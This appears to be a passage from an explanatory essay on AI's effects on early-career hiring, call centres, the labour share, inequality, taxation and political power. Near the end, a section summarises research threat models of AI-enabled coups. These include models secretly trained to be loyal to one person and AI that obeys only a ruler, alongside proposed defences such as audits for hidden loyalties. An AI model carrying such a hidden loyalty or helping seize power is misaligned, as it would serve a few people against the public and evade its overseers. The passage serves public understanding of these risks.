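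Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested the tax explanation by removing computer occupations, and then technology firms, from the data. Neither exclusion changed the result much. The gap has also grown since July 2025, when Congress restored the immediate deduction for domestic research.

The effects of the pandemic hiring boom are harder to separate from those of AI. Exposed jobs held up much better than others early in the pandemic, and by mid-2020 their relative position for young workers was about 13 points above its 2018–19 level. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points, lost by November 2022, only reversed the pandemic gain. That reversal alone would not explain the further 17-point decline since then. But exposed jobs were already losing ground before ChatGPT was released, so part of the later decline may have older causes.

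Offshoring probably cannot explain the whole gap either. The same pattern appears in jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, and companies are unlikely to move jobs like these to another country.

*The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) makes the strongest case that remote work is the cause. They studied 243 million new hires and 407 million job adverts in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia between 2017 and 2025. People can often do AI-exposed jobs remotely, and once Lambert and Schindler allowed for this, the link between AI exposure and early-career hiring became much weaker. Remote work could plausibly reduce early-career hiring because managers find it harder to train beginners they rarely meet.

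When Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied nearly the same method to their payroll data, AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young people among new hires. The disagreement therefore seems to come from the data. Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job adverts and identified junior workers by role, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues used payrolls and identified them by age. The two explanations may also be connected. According to Journal du Net's *Les salariés en télétravail sont les premiers à être remplacés par l'IA* (2026), jobs that are easier to do remotely are also easier to automate.

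Education makes the largest difference. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate for firms followed since 2018 and cuts it by more than two thirds for those followed since 2021. With all three factors included, neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero. If graduates are struggling for a reason unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the lower figures are closer to the truth. But AI is especially good at the written, standardised knowledge that universities teach, so the work graduates do may be more vulnerable to AI, and adjusting for education would then hide some of AI's effect. Among jobs that employ few graduates, the exposed ones have also lost young workers while the less exposed ones gained them, which suggests that trouble among graduates is not the full explanation.

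The ADP firms are also larger than the average American employer and have more staff in exposed occupations. For 2022 to 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed jobs was 13.2 points in the payroll data but only 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, and the survey estimate's margin of error includes zero. In their summary of the update, Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute part of this discrepancy to revisions in how the Census Bureau weights survey answers. Government administrative records show a broadly similar pattern by age and industry. The direction of the effect is therefore better established than its size, and the national figure could be well below 19%.

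### The 1.5 million missing jobs

The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and the nonprofit RAISE US used a simpler method in *Fewer Rungs, New Bridges* (November 2026). They extended the 2005 to 2019 growth trend in American white-collar employment to the present and compared the result with the actual number. The trend projects about 33.4 million jobs, but there are about 31.9 million, according to Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*. The shortfall is 1.5 million jobs, or about 4.5%.

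White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, which accounts for just under half of the shortfall. The remaining 800,000 or so are jobs that employers would have added if the trend had continued. The researchers attribute the missing jobs to a lack of hiring rather than layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job adverts in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its average since 2021. In the broader economy, the share hardly changed.

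A trend line is a weaker comparison than a group of similar workers. The rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs over the same period, so a general recession cannot be the reason, but anything that specifically affected office work could be. April 2023 also came soon after the hiring boom, which makes any later decline look worse. The researchers name higher interest rates and the end of that boom as possible causes.

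The trend is also based on the assumption that the supply of workers keeps growing as it did before the pandemic. American employers added only 57,000 jobs in the month covered by the July 2026 jobs report. *Weak jobs report reveals a labor supply problem years in the making* (Dunham, 2026) attributes this partly to a shortage of workers. A shortage could also hold down white-collar employment, but it would not explain why office jobs disappeared while other employers kept finding workers.

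### France, Sweden, Canada and Denmark

The Banque de France's *Generative AI* (October 2026) describes a pattern much like the American one. Since the end of 2022, employers have cut permanent hiring of young people more sharply in occupations where AI can do or assist with the tasks. Fewer contracts have ended, too. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* puts the drop in hiring at about 75,000 permanent contracts a year for people aged 21 to 29, and Journal du Net puts the fall in junior hiring in office occupations at 28%.

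The French economists also compared total employment at firms that say they use AI intensively with employment at other firms, and found no significant difference. This comparison could hide job losses, because growing firms may adopt AI sooner, and their growth would offset any jobs it eliminated. *How Different Uses of AI Shape Labor Demand* (Aghion, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) found that employment at French firms rose after they adopted AI, except for some uses such as administrative work. Some of this growth may come from competitors losing customers and staff, and that part would not add jobs to the economy as a whole.

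Genre and Parpais report on a spring 2026 survey of about 7,000 French firms, which expect AI to reduce employment moderately over three years and don't plan any significant price cuts. Steady prices would support premise B4, though competition may force firms to cut them anyway.

In Sweden, young people are also finding it harder to get work in fields exposed to AI, while employment of older workers in those fields is rising. But Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) reports that researchers at the university and the institute Ratio attribute the overall fall in job adverts mainly to a weak economy. AI may be affecting who gets jobs more than how many jobs there are.

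Head Topics reported in November 2026 that Statistics Canada had found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring. Hiring of young Canadians had fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI as well as in more exposed jobs, which points to a common cause, such as a slow economy. A comparison group is necessary because data on young programmers alone could make AI seem responsible for the whole decline.

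*Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025) is the best-known study to find no effect. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations and matched their answers to official records of pay and hours. Workers who had adopted chatbots fared the same as those who had not, and the study ruled out an average effect of more than 1% on pay or hours. However, users were saving only about 3% of their working time, which would hardly let an employer manage with fewer people. The data end in 2024, before AI agents could do long tasks, and because the study compared people who already had jobs, it reveals little about those who were not hired.

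*Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (Budget Lab at Yale, October 2025) measured how many workers across the US economy would have to change occupation to restore the mix of jobs that existed when ChatGPT came out. After 33 months, the mix had changed only slightly more than it had at the same stage of the internet's spread, and much of the change had begun before ChatGPT. This measure would barely register the decline in the Stanford data, a loss of well under 1% of jobs, and would not detect a firm replacing two junior accountants with two experienced ones. The Yale result is good evidence against an upheaval by late 2025, but it does not contradict the evidence about young workers.

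### Why the harm may appear first in hiring

A firm can shrink without laying anyone off. Suppose it has 100 employees, 15 leave each year, and it normally replaces them all. If AI lets it manage with 90, it can hire five people that year instead of 15. Employment then falls by 10% and hiring by two thirds, which mostly hurts people looking for their first job.

Employers have good reasons to hire fewer beginners rather than lay off existing staff. Dismissals cost money, damage morale and, in countries such as France, can lead to long legal disputes. A manager who is unsure how well AI will work can also reverse a hiring freeze more easily than layoffs. Beginners also know little about the company and mostly offer general knowledge, which AI has too.

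The Stanford data fit this account. Since 2022, the rate at which young workers leave their jobs has fallen at least as much in exposed occupations as in others, while the gap in hiring rates has grown. When few employers are hiring, people stay in their jobs, which leaves fewer positions to fill. A hiring slowdown hurts beginners whatever its cause. It could hurt those in exposed occupations most, because these occupations often require a degree and so depend more on people who start work at 22 or later. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues found a similar gap in jobs that do not require a degree. They also cite suggestive evidence from California that layoffs have increased among graduates in exposed jobs, so the account may not hold everywhere.

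A fall in hiring may not show up in the unemployment rate. A graduate who cannot find a job at an accounting firm may work in a restaurant, stay at university or stop looking, and American statistics would not count the graduate as unemployed in any of these cases. Lower pay and worse prospects would still harm the graduate. Firms that hire few juniors now will also have few experienced people to promote in ten years, which may add to the harm unless AI can do the experienced workers' jobs by then.

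### Call centres

Call centres are a good place to look for early effects. Much of the work is text or speech, companies can measure how many problems an AI resolves, and customers will not ask many more questions just because answering them costs companies less. Turnover is also high. If a third of the staff leave every year, an employer can cut its workforce by 5% in a year by leaving about one vacancy in seven unfilled.

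Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, reported in October 2026 that global call-centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline followed more than a decade of growth, began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who left for other jobs went into other customer service, sales or office work, usually for less pay. These findings partly answer B5, but the new jobs may be exposed to AI too.

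The Philippines is one of the main countries to which American companies send such work. Its contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, growth of about 3% on a workforce of roughly 1.8 million, according to industry association figures reported by *The Straits Times* in November 2026. The two findings can both be true, because the Philippine figure includes firms that do bookkeeping, medical records and other office work for foreign clients, and it stops at the end of 2025. Companies may also have moved some work there from richer countries while needing fewer people in total.

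Offshoring alone could explain a decline in rich countries, but it would not reduce the number of call-centre workers worldwide unless each worker abroad handled more calls. The global fall is therefore better evidence of AI's effect than a fall in the United States would be. It is not conclusive, since older kinds of automation, such as self-service websites, also reduce calls. Among American customer service representatives, employment has held up much better for older workers than for the youngest, according to a policy brief from Stanford's SIEPR.

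A fall of 5.3% in less than three years is modest for an occupation that AI companies have targeted from the start. It supports the view that AI can reverse an industry's growth, but it is much smaller than the collapse that some forecasts imply for office work as a whole.

### The forecasts against the data

May 2026, the earliest date in Amodei's forecast, passed without half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappearing or unemployment reaching 10–20%. But so far employers have cut hiring before cutting existing staff, as he expected.

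Employment of young workers in exposed occupations is a reasonable substitute for a count of entry-level white-collar jobs, which no statistic measures directly. In June 2026 it was at 89% of its 2022 level, after falling by about 3% a year. To reach 50% by May 2030, it would have to fall by nearly 14% a year. At that steady rate it would be at about 77% in June 2027, so a figure above 85% then would put the forecast well behind schedule.

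The unemployment forecast is harder to judge halfway through, because the rate may not rise steadily. The US rate was about 4.2% when Amodei spoke. The table shows what it would be in May 2027 under two scenarios. In the first, it rises by the same amount each year. In the second, the increase since 2025 doubles each year, as it might if AI took over work at an accelerating pace.

| Unemployment in May 2030 | May 2027, steady rise | May 2027, increase doubles each year |
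|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6.5% | 4.9% |
| 20% | 10.5% | 6.2% |

An unemployment rate of 4.5% in May 2027 would therefore be strong evidence against a steady rise but only weak evidence against a late surge. American unemployment doubled from 5% to 10% between December 2007 and October 2009, so it could still reach 10% by 2030 even if it were low in early 2028. A high rate would not prove the forecast right either, since an ordinary recession can produce one.

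White-collar employment would also have to fall much faster to match Anthropic's extreme scenario, in which cognitive employment drops by 21.5% by 2030. The Burning Glass count covers a narrower group of jobs, but the same percentage drop would take it from 31.9 million to about 25 million. The count would fall by an average of about 1.7 million jobs a year, more than eight times the rate since April 2023. At a steady pace, it would be near 30 million by mid-2027.

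In Amodei's forecast, the entry-level job losses are also too small to account for the rise in unemployment. Young people in exposed occupations are less than 6% of workers in the ADP sample. If half of them lost their jobs and none found another, unemployment would rise by less than three percentage points, to about 7%. Some entry-level workers are older than 25, but a rate of 10% or more would almost certainly require heavy job losses among experienced workers too. So far, employment of experienced workers in exposed occupations has kept pace with that of their peers in less exposed ones.

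Employment data can test Suleyman's forecast only indirectly, because it was about tasks rather than jobs. Anthropic put AI use at 1.4% of all tasks in mid-2026. Even if that estimate is several times too low, AI use would have to spread extraordinarily fast for AI to be doing most of the tasks in professions such as law and accounting by August 2027. Farley predicted that AI would halve the number of white-collar jobs, which would leave about 16 million on the Burning Glass count. He gave no date, so no figure for 2027 or 2030 can refute his prediction.

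The unemployment rate may be one of the last measures to show a large change. An earlier sign would be a gap between jobs exposed to AI and unexposed jobs among workers in their thirties and forties, or people leaving exposed jobs at a higher rate. Payroll data through June 2026 showed neither. The models that can finish a week's work came out after that, so the 2027 data will be the first real test of their effect on employment.

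## Who would gain the income and power that workers lose?

When a company replaces an employee with AI, the money it used to spend on the salary goes to its customers, its shareholders or the companies that supply the AI. A government that relied on the employee's work and taxes may also need the employee less. The claim about office work is therefore connected to the claim about winning the race to AGI, because the owners of machines that can do human work could gain both the income and the power that workers lose.

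### Following one salary

Suppose an employee costs a company $100,000 a year, and AI can do the same work with $5,000 of computing. The table shows who gets the $100,000 afterwards.

| | Customers, through lower prices | The company's owners | Suppliers of models, chips and power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers compete, and so do companies in the industry | $95,000 | Almost nothing extra | $5,000 |
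| Suppliers compete, but the company has few rivals | Almost nothing | $95,000 | $5,000 |
| One supplier has the only adequate model | Almost nothing | Almost nothing extra | Almost $100,000 |

Who gets the money saved on wages depends mostly on competition, though a shortage of chips can send much of it to the chipmaker, as has happened with Nvidia. If electricity or land with a grid connection is even scarcer than chips, the money goes to whoever owns the scarcer resource.

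Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, described two extremes in a July speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards* (2026). In one, competition turns AI into a cheap commodity that any small business can use. In the other, a few companies dominate and the returns go mainly to their owners.

Customers have gained a lot from past innovation. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had kept only about 2% of the value of their innovations since 1948. But lower prices do little for the person who lost the job. If the company in the example has a million customers, eliminating the employee's salary saves each of them about ten cents a year.

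Higher profits reach fewer people than lower prices do. According to Barr, the poorer half of American households hold less than 3% of the country's wealth, while the richest tenth hold 59%.

The government also loses tax revenue. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo estimated in 2020 that American taxes took 25% to 33% of what employers spent on labour, but only about 5% of the return on equipment and software. The salary in the example therefore brought in roughly $30,000 of tax. The government gets some of that back when shareholders pay tax on their profits, or when customers spend the money they save on things other people make.

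### The American labour share in 2026

American workers now receive a smaller share of national income than at any time on record. Employees' pay and benefits made up 49.6% of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to Commerce Department data in International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Gross domestic income is all the income that workers, owners and the government earn from production in the country, about $33 trillion a year. Workers will probably receive less than half of it in 2026, for the first year since records began in 1929. Their share was 53.0% in 2021, 51.5% in 2023 and 50.9% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Shares of gross domestic income* (2026). The fall since 2021 amounts to about $1.1 trillion a year.

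Another official measure of labor's share of income, reported in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026), is also at a record low. It covers businesses outside farming and counts part of what self-employed people earn as pay, so the 52.8% isn't directly comparable with the 49.6%.

Workers' total pay can rise even as their share of national income falls. If national income grows by 10% and total pay by 7%, workers' share falls from 51% to 49.6%.

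The decline in the labour share, the portion of income that goes to workers, began long before AI could do office work, so it is too early to blame AI for it. According to Liberty Street Economics, a blog of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, the share stayed near 63% for much of the post-war period and started to fall in the early 2000s. Economists there list older technology, the rise of a few "superstar" firms and higher profit margins as possible causes. Axios' *The AI boom belongs to capital, not workers* (2026) adds weaker unions and the movement of work abroad. The economist Brent Neiman notes that the share has also fallen outside the United States, which counts against purely American explanations. S&P Global (2026) reports that the bank's economists also found that the fall since the pandemic resembled those in earlier recessions.

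AI has also done too little work so far to explain the whole change. Anthropic estimates that people did 1.4% of tasks with AI in mid-2026. Even if workers had lost all the pay for those tasks, their share would have fallen by only about 0.7 percentage points, compared with the actual fall of 3.4 points since 2021. In most of these tasks, AI was probably helping someone who kept the job. Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement" of workers, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026).

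Part of the fall may come from the way statisticians measure income. Joel Prakken, formerly chief US economist at S&P Global, argues that labour's share has not fallen at all since ChatGPT came out, "when correctly measured". His main correction is for customs duties. Suppose a country's income is 100, of which 51 is pay, and a new tariff adds 1 to prices. Total income becomes 101 and labour's share falls to 50.5%, though nobody's pay has changed and no company has earned more. ITIF's *The False Panic Over Workers' Declining Share of Income* similarly warns that money missing from wages has not necessarily gone to profits, because national income has other parts, such as the rent that homeowners in effect pay themselves. (ITIF is a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies.)

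Corporate profits rose by $384 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $206 billion in the third, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Some of the increase comes from the AI boom, which can lower labour's share of income without replacing any workers. Nvidia's profit is running at about $260 billion a year, twice as much as a year ago. If all of Nvidia's increase counted as American income, it would lower labour's share by about 0.2 percentage points, because Nvidia earns so much with so few employees. If AI were replacing workers and taking their income, labour's share would fall fastest in the industries that use AI most.

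### When capital needs no workers

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the Stanford economist Trammell and the podcast host Patel argue that if AI and robots can eventually do everything, inequality would grow without limit unless governments acted. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 argument that the rich pull ahead because they save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings.

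Most economists think Piketty was wrong about the past, and Trammell and Patel agree. Capital has always needed workers to use it. A worker gets little use from a third hammer, so as the rich accumulate capital, the return on each unit falls and workers become more valuable. Robots that can build and operate other robots would end this dependence on workers. More capital would then no longer raise wages, and its return would stay high however much of it there was.

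Even small differences in saving would then greatly widen the wealth gap over time. Suppose everyone earns 20% a year on their wealth and nobody earns a wage. One family has $10 million and reinvests 80% of its income, so its wealth grows by 16% a year. Another has $100,000 and reinvests half, so its wealth grows by 10%. After 30 years, the richer family has about $860 million and the poorer one $1.7 million. Both are far better off, but the richer family now has almost 500 times as much as the poorer one, up from 100 times. A family that started with no wealth would still have none, and about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt.

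Trammell and Patel measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and over 0.9 for shares in listed companies. They suggest that full automation could raise the coefficient for income to about 0.95, even before differences in saving widen the gap. The highest national figure on record is South Africa's 0.63 in 2014. Ordinary families would gain less than their present wealth suggests because much of it is in their homes, which are not used in automated production.

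Small investors also miss much of the growth of new companies. Privately held companies accounted for 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 and account for 19% now. The public could buy Anthropic's shares only after its early backers had made enormous gains.

*Uneven Growth* (Moll, Rachel and Restrepo, 2021) shows that income can start shifting toward the wealthy well before full automation. Automation raises the return on wealth, so the income of people who already own a lot grows faster than that of people who live on wages.

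### The economists' replies

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, separates two claims in the essay, either of which could be wrong even if the other is right. The first is that labour's share of income will go to zero. The second is that only a global, progressive tax on capital could then contain inequality.

Labour's share of income falls to zero only if capital can replace people in all important work. Trammell and Patel accept that labour's share could even rise as long as some of that work still needs a person. They expect the last of it to be automated eventually because automating it would be so valuable, but they give no date.

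Wages can also rise while labour's share falls. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share whenever the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers is above 1, but it lowers wages only if the elasticity is above a second, higher threshold. Under the paper's main assumptions, 10% more AI capital reduces labour's share from 53% of output to roughly 52.5%, while wages rise. People who care mainly about living standards may accept that, but it is less reassuring if wealth also buys political influence.

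Another objection is that fortunes seldom last, because heirs spend them, divide them or invest badly. *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth* (Arnott, Bernstein and Wu, 2015) found that only 34 of the 400 people on *Forbes*'s first list of the richest Americans, in 1982, were still on it in 2014. Trammell and Patel reply that new entrepreneurs displace many old fortunes, and that this would stop once AI did the entrepreneurs' work for whoever owned it. Every family could also have an excellent AI investment adviser. A family could still spend its fortune, but the argument requires only that some families don't.

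Many economists dislike taxes on capital because these taxes discourage investment. That would do more harm in an automated economy, where growth comes from building more machines. In January 2026, Trammell and Patel added a note accepting that a flat tax on consumption, with the proceeds shared equally, would avoid this problem in a simple model. They still prefer to tax wealth progressively, because a flat tax would leave ownership concentrated among a few people.

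### Countries without leading AI companies

Countries that import AI can gain a great deal. If a Kenyan hospital gets expert diagnoses for a few dollars, most of the benefit stays in Kenya. But countries that export office work stand to lose income. Suppose an American company pays $12,000 a year for a worker in a Philippine call centre, then replaces that worker with AI for $2,000 a year. The company or its customers save $10,000, the AI supplier gets $2,000, and the Philippines loses all $12,000 of foreign income, including the tax on it.

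For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster than rich ones, because imported machines and methods made their plentiful labour much more productive. Trammell and Patel think this would end once machines no longer needed workers, and that each country's wealth relative to the others would then be roughly proportional to the capital it started with. Oil or minerals would help a few countries, but natural resources earn only about 5% of the world's income, and foreigners own many of the resources in poor countries.

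AI companies are difficult to tax. Countries mostly tax a company's profits where it has staff, property and patents, but Anthropic or OpenAI can serve millions of customers in a country where it has none of these. Britain and several other countries have responded by taxing the local revenue of large digital companies. Britain's 2% tax covers search engines, social media and online marketplaces. The United States treats such taxes as discrimination against its companies. In June 2025 President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax, and Canada dropped it two days later. In January 2026 the countries behind a 15% global minimum tax on corporate profits agreed to exempt American multinationals from its main cross-border rules.

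Governments can still charge sales tax on AI services, though their own citizens pay most of it. They can run open-weight models in local data centres, which keeps the AI supplier's margin in the country, though the chipmaker's still goes abroad. They can also own shares in the foreign companies. Norway has no leading AI company, but its oil fund holds about 1.5% of the world's listed shares, including a stake in Nvidia. The fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. Few countries that depend on exporting office work have a comparable fund.

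### Governments that no longer need their people

All these remedies depend on a government that wants to help its citizens. Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *Dos Capital* that people who debate the economics of AGI often leave key assumptions unstated. An important one here is that today's political system, with its elections and property rights, would survive full automation.

According to a long-standing argument, ordinary people have political power because the state needs them. A strike can stop an economy, and a conscript army has to be willing to fight. In *Taxing the Rich* (2016), Kenneth Scheve and David Stasavage found that countries raised taxes on the wealthy most sharply when they mobilised mass armies in the world wars, because the public expected the rich to sacrifice too. Governments also need workers' taxes. Income and payroll taxes, mostly on pay, supply more than four fifths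 of US federal revenue.

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025) that AGI would weaken all of these incentives. They compare it to the "resource curse", the tendency of some oil-rich governments to neglect their people. A ruler who lives on oil revenue gains little by paying for schools or allowing free enterprise. Likewise, a government that got its revenue from a few AI companies and used machines as police and soldiers would gain less by educating its citizens and have less to fear from their anger.

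*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, extends the argument to people who do own AI, and it doesn't assume that anyone intends harm. Companies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because people vote and buy things, and partly because these institutions need human workers. That need disappears as each of them replaces people with AI to keep up with its competitors. The influence people have through voting and buying may also weaken, for example if companies use their AI profits to lobby for laws that suit them. Owners who kept making decisions themselves would lose to owners who let AI make them, so even the owners could end up with little control.

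### Norway, Kuwait and the pensioners

Norway, the usual counterexample, found a great deal of oil in 1969 and remained a democracy with generous public services. But it was already a stable democracy, and it still needed its people, most of whom work outside the oil industry and pay tax. The wider evidence is mixed. In *The Oil Curse* (2012), Michael Ross found that oil had made dictatorships last longer since about 1980, but had not generally brought down established democracies. In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo studied countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for resources to cause dictatorship.

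Kuwait and Qatar suggest another outcome. Their governments need little tax from citizens and provide them with subsidised housing, free health care and well-paid public jobs, but allow them only limited political rights. Migrant workers do most of the labour and receive far less. A state can therefore support people whose work it doesn't need, but it also decides who qualifies for that support.

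Pensioners are a better test of whether votes alone can protect people. Most of them no longer work, pay much less tax than they used to and could not fight in a war. Yet politicians are afraid to cut their benefits. About three quarters of Americans over 65 voted in 2024, compared with fewer than half of those under 25. But pensioners also have allies among workers, who have elderly parents and expect to retire themselves. And pensioners' votes count only if human officials report the result honestly and human soldiers accept it, and a fully automated state might have neither.

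Together, these cases count against the idea that people lose their rights as soon as a government can do without them. They support the narrower claim that institutions from before the windfall largely determine what happens after it. Trammell and Patel add that people can have power through their ability to do damage as well as through what they produce. They think a society could deliberately keep such power widely spread, though they do not explain in detail how to do so safely.

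### A small group that takes over

Political power could also change hands suddenly. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought argue that advanced AI would remove the main obstacle to a coup, the need for many people to carry it out. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed. In December 2024, the South Korean president declared martial law. Commanders later testified that they had not carried out orders to drag lawmakers out of parliament, which voted within hours to end martial law.

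Davidson and colleagues describe three ways in which AI could make such refusals irrelevant:

- A head of state replaces soldiers and officials with AI that obeys only one person.
- Someone at an AI company secretly trains a model to be loyal to them, and it keeps that loyalty when the government and the armed forces adopt it.
- A few people have sole access to the best AI and use it to plan a takeover, hack their opponents or design weapons.

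The last of these depends on a large lead. If several companies have similar models, the authorities can use one to defend against another, so the narrow gap between OpenAI and Anthropic offers some protection. A model with a secret loyalty could spread as an ordinary product even if its developer had no lead. Anyone attempting a coup would still have to control streets, barracks and television stations, and no army yet has robots that could do this alone. An elected leader who already commanded an automated army would face fewer obstacles than a company.

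Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train AI to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties and avoid giving any one person control of the most capable systems. They also want armed forces to buy AI from several suppliers. Companies have adopted some of these recommendations. In the constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, Anthropic tells the model to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. But a government may not accept such limits, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed, and a company's rule cannot stop someone who secretly retrains the model.

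### Taxes, public shares and payments

Most proposals for sharing the income from AI tax it, give the public part of the ownership, or pay everyone directly.

| Proposal | What it would fix | Main weakness | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on wealth or large inheritances | Growing concentration of ownership | Owners can move capital abroad | The US now exempts the first $15 million of each estate; French MPs rejected a 2% tax on fortunes above €100 million in 2025 |
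| Tax on the use of AI | Some of the lost tax on pay | It makes useful AI more expensive | Amodei suggested about 3% of revenue |
| Public stake in AI companies | Citizens' lack of capital income | The state profits from protecting the companies | The US owns about 10% of Intel, but not for this purpose |
| Equal payment to everyone | Loss of income | It costs a great deal, and politicians can cut it | Alaska pays a small annual dividend from its oil fund |

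The AI industry is still much too small to pay for a basic income. Paying every American adult $1,000 a month would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or 10% of national income. A 3% tax on OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, recently about $131 billion a year, would raise $4 billion, or about $15 per adult. To cover the whole cost at that rate, AI revenue would have to reach $107 trillion, more than three times the American economy. A basic income of this size would therefore need much broader taxes. It would become affordable if AI added 32% to GDP by 2030, as in Anthropic's extreme scenario. The payments would then take about 30% of the gain.

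A payment would also change how much people work, though perhaps not by much. In a study that Altman helped to fund, 1,000 low-income Americans received $1,000 a month for three years from 2020. They worked 1.3 fewer hours a week than a comparison group that received $50 a month. A reduction like that would hardly matter if the economy no longer needed their labour. The study is weak evidence of how people would live without any prospect of a job.

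Unlike payments, shares stay with their owners when the government changes. In 2021 Altman proposed that large American companies hand over shares worth 2.5% of their value each year to a fund for all adults, alongside a 2.5% tax on private land. OpenAI also suggested a public wealth fund in *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* in 2026. As a safeguard, the company once capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything more going to its nonprofit parent. In October 2025 it replaced the cap with ordinary shares and left the nonprofit with about 26% of the company.

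The United States has taken one small step towards wider ownership. A 2025 law gives $1,000 in an index fund to every American child born from 2025 to 2028. At a return of 7% a year, this would grow to about $3,400 by the child's 18th birthday. Trammell and Patel suggest a similar but larger "baby bonus", funded by a tax on large inheritances. They also propose making it easier for small savers to invest in private companies, and requiring the very rich to spend a minimum share of their wealth.

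Full automation would make it easier to move capital out of reach of a tax. If a country raised its tax on capital today, investors earning 5% who put all their new money elsewhere would take about a decade to have twice as much abroad as at home. At a return of 100%, Trammell and Patel calculate, they could do it within a year. Robot factories would also no longer need to be near skilled workers. Trammell and Patel therefore think that the tax would have to be global, and that a country that refused to join could grow rich enough to ignore the others.

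Politicians can cut even an extremely popular payment, as they did in Alaska. The state has paid its residents an annual dividend since 1982, but in 2016, with oil revenue falling, the governor vetoed about half of the money for it. The state's supreme court ruled the following year that he had the power to do so. Alaskans could vote against him, but a Filipino who lost a job to American AI would have no claim to an American dividend and no vote on it.
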